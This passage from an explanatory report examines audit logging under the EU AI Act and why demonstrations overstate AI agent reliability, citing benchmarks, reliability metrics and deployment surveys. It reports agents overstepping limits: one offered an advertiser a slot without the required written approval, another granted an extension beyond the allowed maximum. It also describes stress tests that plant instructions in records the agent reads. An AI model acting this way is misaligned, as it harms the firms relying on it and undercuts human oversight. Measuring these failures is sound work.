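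Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. A provider that follows a harmonised European standard can presume compliance with the corresponding part of the Act. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and the others were still in development. One of those is prEN 18229-1, which covers logging, transparency and human oversight. AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisory agency, lists it as a relevant reference in its guidance. Until the standard is final, providers have no official European list of fields to copy.

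### Surveillance, personal data and expense

A log of the agent's work also records when the bookkeeper gave each approval and how long it took. This is good evidence of whether oversight was real, since forty approvals in a minute would suggest that nobody was reading. But an employer could use the same figures to rank staff by speed, and bookkeepers who knew this might approve faster and ask fewer questions. The fuller records of delegation and oversight that *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* calls for would increase this risk.

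The firm can reduce it by deciding in advance who may open the log and for what purpose, and by telling staff. For example, it could let an auditor see individual approvals after an incident but show managers only team totals. If the firm fed the approval times into an AI system that evaluates employees, that system might be high-risk, since worker management is on the Commission's list.

A log that records full inputs can also duplicate personal data. If the agent opened the owner's salary correspondence, the log contains a second copy, perhaps one that more people can read than the original mailbox. EU data protection law lets people demand erasure of their data in some circumstances, but an append-only log is designed to prevent deletion.

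One solution is to keep the content out of the chain. The log stores a fingerprint of each email and a link to a separate, encrypted copy. When the firm deletes the copy, the chain still matches because it never contained the text. An auditor can't recover the deleted email, but can confirm that a copy somebody else kept is the one the agent read. Someone could work out a short item, such as a four-digit code, from its fingerprint by trying all 10,000 possibilities, so the software should mix in a secret value before calculating the fingerprint.

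Storage is probably the smallest cost of keeping these records. Suppose the model receives an average of 400 kilobytes of text at each of the 200 steps in an invoice run. Saving the full text at every step takes 80 megabytes per run, most of it repeated, while saving each new message once takes less than one megabyte. If a company has 10,000 such runs a day, saving the full text would produce about 144 terabytes in six months. At an assumed price of €0.02 per gigabyte per month, storing that would cost about €2,900 a month, compared with roughly €30 if each message were saved only once.

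Reading the logs takes far more work. If the same company checked 1% of its runs and each check took half an hour, it would need 50 hours of work every day. It would do better to have ordinary software search all the runs for known problems, such as payments to recently changed accounts, and have people read those cases along with a small random sample. The random sample gives the company a chance of finding problems that nobody has thought to search for.

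## Does an impressive demonstration show that an agent is dependable?

An audit log covers work an agent has already done, so a firm deciding whether to buy an agent usually has to judge it from a demonstration. Suppose a salesperson gives the invoice agent five invoices, and it matches, enters and pays each one correctly while the owner watches. This shows that the agent can do the job under those conditions, but not how often it would succeed, how it would handle a changed bank account, or how much money the firm could lose in a day from its mistakes.

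A failed run can look successful. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, tested 18 models on 507 simulated business tasks, such as refunds, bookings and insurance claims, and used software to compare the final records with the correct ones. In one run, a customer asked for more time to pay an insurance bill. The agent checked the customer's identity, saw two payment arrangements in the past 12 months, granted an extension and politely confirmed the new date. The maximum was two, so the run failed, but someone who didn't know the rule would probably have been impressed. Among 79,853 failed runs by 12 of the models, about 81% ended normally after the agent had used a tool that changes records.

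### Choosing the run, the task and the setting

A seller who can repeat a demonstration can make a poor agent look good without faking anything, by showing only a successful attempt. An agent that succeeds in one attempt out of five will succeed at least once in ten attempts about 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

A demonstration can mislead even when it is genuine. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a job for one day in a simulated organisation, with other AI models playing their colleagues. In one task, the agent is a television programming director on a day when a network broadcast displaces a local show. It must not offer the affected advertiser a new slot until the sales manager agrees in writing. Astra 6.2, the best agent in the test, followed this rule in only one of its three runs. In one of the other two, it tried to withdraw the offer after the advertiser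 had received it. A video of only the run in which it followed the rule would suggest that the agent understands it.

The choice of task matters as much. Of the month's 40 invoices, 34 are ordinary. If the salesperson picked five at random, there would be a 42% chance that all five were ordinary and an 87.5% chance that they didn't include Marsh Paper's invoice. A shop and a hotel should also expect different results from the same model. In the tests by Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 81% of attempts at retail tasks but only 50% of attempts at travel bookings.

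Researchers also select tasks, but they often choose harder ones. Barres and colleagues kept only tasks that at least one of four models had failed during development. Agents therefore probably score lower on these tasks than they would on a random sample of office work.

Demonstrations also tend to take place in tidy settings. Lia and Roy Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, measured how much this can help an agent. They ran 618 tasks in a clean setting, then ran them again with up to four hazards:

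- a message from someone other than the user, asking for a change to the task;
- an instruction planted in a record that the agent has to read;
- a prompt to change something in an app that the task doesn't require;
- a tool that fails without reporting whether the change went through.

Average success across 16 models fell from 69.5% in the clean setting to 31.3% with all the hazards present. Claude Fable 5.1 fell from 96.6% to 56.0%. For the stronger models, the most damaging hazard was the message from someone else, which resembles the invoice agent's problem with the email about Marsh Paper's account. For 12 of the 13 models that had four attempts, even the best of four attempts with the hazards was worse than a single attempt without them.

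The experiment shows that an agent that performs well in a clean setting may not do so in a messy one. But the 31.3% does not estimate everyday performance, because few real tasks contain all four hazards, and in most scenarios the researchers told the agent to read the messages or emails so that it would come across them.

Advertisers can choose which run, task and setting to show. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Shome and colleagues, who analysed marketing materials and ran user studies, and found gaps in what the agents could do.

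### Average success and repeated success

A success rate is more informative than a demonstration, but two agents with the same rate can differ in how dependable they are. Suppose agent A succeeds 90% of the time on each task. Agent B always succeeds on half of its tasks and 80% of the time on the rest.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 90% | 90% |
| Chance of at least one success in eight runs of a task | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% |
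| Chance of eight successes in eight runs of a task | 43% | 58% |

For agent A, the last figure is 0.9⁸. For agent B, it is the average of 100% for the easy half and 0.8⁸, or about 17%, for the other half.

Researchers call the last measure pass^k, the share of tasks that an agent completes in all of *k* runs, averaged over tasks. It comes from τ-bench, a 2024 test of customer service agents. The similar-looking pass@k is the chance of at least one success in *k* runs. Jarmak points out that both can be calculated from the same repeated trials, and recommends the one that matches how the agent will be used. If someone can check several attempts and keep the best, pass@k is appropriate. An invoice agent sends each payment once, so the firm needs pass^k.

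Both measures are based on repeating the same task. If the firm instead gave each agent eight different tasks chosen at random, each agent would have a 43% chance of completing all eight without a mistake. Agent B would still be easier to work with, because the firm could learn which half of the tasks it always gets right and check its work only on the others.

Real agents differ more than these two. Li and colleagues ran every task 20 times with each model.

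| Model | Average success | Tasks completed at least once | Tasks completed all 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79% | 48% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91% | 25% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71% | 46% |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 94% | 13% |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 have almost the same average success rate. Someone filming demonstrations could get a successful run from Kimi K3 on 94% of the tasks, compared with 71% for GPT-6 Astra. But GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run on more than three times as many tasks as Kimi K3.

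The last column uses the actual counts, such as 241 of 507 tasks for Claude Opus 5. The paper's pass^20 figures are higher for the less consistent models because the paper raises each task's success rate to the 20th power, so a task that succeeds in 19 of 20 runs still counts as 36% of a fully dependable one.

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) found a similar split on difficult programming tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit at least once on 47 tasks, compared with 36 for GPT-6 Astra. But GPT-6 Astra earned full credit in all five runs on 15 tasks, compared with only 9 for Claude Opus 5.5. In the simulated workdays, Astra 6.2 solved 84.0% of tasks at least once and 50.0% in all three runs. A single demonstration could therefore have shown either success or failure on about a third of the tasks.

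### Four dimensions of reliability

Repeating a task under the same conditions gives a firm only part of the information it needs. Rabanser and colleagues made the fullest attempt to measure the rest. They took four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and turned them into twelve measures for agents. The table gives a main formula for each dimension. All scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

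| Dimension | What it asks | Main formula | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent get the same result each time? | (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the success rate on a task | A 90% success rate scores 0.64 |
| Robustness | Does it still work when conditions change? | Success under changed conditions ÷ normal success, capped at 1 | A fall from 80% to 72% scores 0.90 |
| Predictability | Does its confidence show when it will fail? | 1 − the average of (confidence − result)², where the result is 1 or 0 | Being 90% confident and wrong scores 0.19 |
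| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how badly? | 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity) | Violations in 4% of tasks, with severity 0.5, score 0.98 |

The consistency formula is based on the variance of an outcome that is either success or failure. For a success rate *p*, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest, at 0.25, when *p* is 50%. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives the consistency score, (2*p* − 1)². An agent that succeeds half the time on every task scores 0 because its outcomes are unpredictable. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1. Overall consistency also covers whether the agent takes similar actions in a similar order and uses similar amounts of time and money.

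Predictability has two parts, calibration and discrimination. An agent that handles 90 of 100 invoices correctly and reports 90% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but the bookkeeper can't tell which ten are wrong. Its predictability score would be 0.91. An agent that reported 95% confidence on the correct invoices and 30% on the wrong ones would score about 0.99, because it also discriminates between correct and wrong invoices.

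Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average could hide a rare disaster. In their example, two imaginary file-management agents have the same 80% success rate, even though one sometimes puts a file in the wrong folder and the other sometimes permanently deletes shared documents.

The researchers tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, which tests general assistants on web research and work with files, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench whose answers an earlier audit had verified. Each agent did each task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random, changed data formats, and asked the agents afterwards how confident they were.

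Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months of releases, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. The results varied by dimension:

- **Consistency** stayed low, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of actions each time but in a different order.
- **Robustness** to tool failures and changed formats was high for most models. Some agents still did clearly worse when the same instruction was phrased differently.
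- **Predictability** improved in one respect, since newer models were better at estimating their overall success rate. On GAIA, they were no better at telling which tasks they had got wrong.
- **Safety** improved, with far fewer rule violations in the newest models. The most common violation on τ-bench was a wrong charge or refund, which is also the kind an invoice agent is likely to commit.

### Did reliability really lag behind?

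Part of this gap comes from how the study defines consistency. Suppose an agent's success rate on every task rises from 10% to 50% and then to 90%. Its consistency score starts at 0.64, falls to 0 and returns to 0.64, while its chance of eight successes in a row rises from almost zero to 43%. The formula is designed to separate consistency from accuracy, which is useful for diagnosing an agent. But agents can get better at succeeding every time, which is what most buyers mean by dependable, even if their consistency score stays flat. Some robustness scores also had little room to rise because they were already near the maximum.

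Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. They used only two benchmarks, tested one software set-up on each, and relied on a language model to judge safety. They also turned off the deliberate randomness in the models' output where they could, so agents in ordinary use may be less consistent than those tested. Readers of an early version found a mistake in the consistency calculation, and the researchers credit them in the conference paper.

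Other researchers have criticized the study little so far. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) objects that the study "lacks empirical validation at scale", which is hard to reconcile with the 15 models in the conference version. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) cites the study's finding with approval and reports uneven reliability even on elementary prompts.

Two agents with equal accuracy can differ in a way that matters to users. One may fail on the same few tasks every time, while the other fails on different tasks in each run. A more basic objection to measuring reliability separately is that sufficiently capable models will also be reliable. Rabanser and colleagues reply that this is true only at perfect accuracy, which current models are far from reaching on realistic tasks.

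### How firms make imperfect agents usable

Firms have put agents to work despite these weaknesses, mostly by limiting what they can do. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and, between July and October 2025, surveyed 306 practitioners, 86 of whom had agents in production or in pilots with real users. Among the 60 deployed systems with data on the number of steps, 68% ran at most 10 before a person stepped in, and 47% ran fewer than five.

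Of the 20 teams the researchers interviewed, 16 used a fixed workflow instead of letting the agent plan the whole job. One agent, which prepares requests for medical insurance approval, always looks up the coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is necessary, then identifies risks. It decides how to do each step but can't change the order. Another agent investigates software faults and writes reports for engineers, but it can't change the live system. The researchers conclude that these teams deliberately gave up some capability in exchange for control.

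A newer model doesn't automatically make an agent more dependable. Some teams kept an old model running alongside its replacement because they had built their instructions and tests around the old model's behaviour, and switching could break the workflow.

These results cover successful deployments, many of which the researchers found through their professional networks, and they predate the models of late 2026. They show how firms made agents dependable enough to use in 2025, but looser limits on agents may be appropriate now.

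### The case for looser limits

Tight limits cause more interruptions. The invoice run takes about 200 actions, so stopping for approval every ten would interrupt the bookkeeper about 20 times. At €5 per interruption, this would cost €100 a month, much of it spent approving harmless searches. Frequent requests also make people less alert to the dangerous ones.

There is good evidence that newer models are more dependable as well as more capable. In the tests by Li and colleagues, GPT-5.2 completed 44 of the 507 tasks in all 20 runs, GPT-5.4 completed 128 and GPT-6 Astra completed 231. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 70 and Claude Opus 5 completed 241. Progress was uneven, with GPT-5.6 Sol completing only 82, but the overall gain is large. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 are newer than any model that Rabanser and colleagues tested, so dependability may have improved since their study.

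An agent can succeed on every attempt almost as often as it succeeds on average when the work is easy and well specified. When Li and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 a set of short programming exercises, it solved 95.2% of them on average and 94.5% in all five attempts.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) found a similar trend on much harder tasks in software, mathematics, medicine and other fields. When models could use a lot of computation on each task, newer ones usually solved harder problems and did so more reliably. However, the models could submit answers repeatedly, and in some tests they learned whether each answer was correct, whereas an invoice agent can't try several bank accounts until it finds the right one.

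Agents have also become much better at completing paid projects. The Remote Labor Index gives agents real freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent managed 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. A firm that still limits its agent because of how agents performed in 2025 may be giving up a lot of useful work. But Claude Fable 5.2 did not meet that standard on more than half of the projects, and the score doesn't show whether it would succeed on the same project twice.

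The large software rewrites of 2026 are more striking. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Jarred Sumner describes moving about 535,000 lines of code to another programming language in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude. According to the newsletter Engineer's Codex, GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines in about three and a half months, a job that might once have taken a team a year or two. Work of this size could not have been done so quickly if a person had to approve every ten steps.

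But both projects had expert supervision, and rewrites are unusually easy to check, because engineers can compare the new program's behaviour with the old one's. The invoice agent has no comparable way to check whether Marsh Paper really changed banks. Published rewrites are also a selected sample, since engineers have more reason to write about a rewrite that worked than one they abandoned.

Greater capability also seems to help some kinds of dependability much more than others. Barres and colleagues compared agents' results with an index of general capability and found a correlation of 0.30 for keeping confidences and 0.87 for everything else. Giving the models more time to reason reduced failures to take required actions by 30%, but reduced forbidden actions by only 10%. On average, agents passed 92.8% of the technically difficult checks and 61.3% of those that called for discretion and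 fairness.

The average agent did better than professionals who worked the same days on everything except discretion, where it did no better. These results suggest loosening an agent's limits separately for each type of action. A better model may justify letting the invoice agent match and enter invoices without interruption, but it is a weaker reason to let the agent decide whom to pay or what to tell a supplier.

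### What to ask for instead

According to Pan, Hong and Xie, a claim that an AI system is reliable is valid only if it comes with a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and evidence. A demonstration usually lacks at least the first two. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends that test reports cover repeated runs, recurring failures, the frequency and severity of errors, and how well the agent recovers. It also advises setting the minimum acceptable results before testing and not combining the measures into one score.

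The table applies this advice to the invoice agent.

| What to ask for | Example |
|---|---|
| A definition of failure | Paying a bill twice is a failure, even if every tool call worked |
| Results for every run, including failures | Each test invoice processed 20 times, with the number handled correctly every time |
| Tasks chosen by the buyer | Last quarter's invoices, plus some duplicates and changed accounts |
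| Results under bad conditions | The bank connection drops, an email asks for a different account, or the bookkeeper words the instruction differently |
| The worst errors and the recovery | The largest wrong payment, and how long the agent or the firm took to correct it |
| The exact version tested | The same model, tools and standing rules that the firm will use |

Someone also has to check each run against a list of specific criteria. When Barres and colleagues asked five models to grade agents' runs without such a list, four missed more than half of the failures. An owner who watches a demonstration without one may do no better.

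A record without failures is stronger evidence when it covers more runs. An agent that fails 10% of the time has about a 5% chance of completing 28 runs without a failure. A user needs 29 clean runs to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 10%, and about 300 to be equally confident that it is below 1%. These figures assume that the runs are independent and resemble the real work, so running one easy invoice 300 times would provide very little evidence about Marsh Paper.

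How good the results need to be depends on whether a person checks the agent's work. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant when its work is reviewed, but unacceptable when it acts alone. The firm could start by letting the agent prepare payments for the bookkeeper to send. If the agent meets the agreed minimum over a few months, it could pay known accounts by itself. Even a few hundred runs without an error couldn't rule out a rare but very expensive mistake, so the payment software should keep holding payments to changed accounts however well the agent performs.
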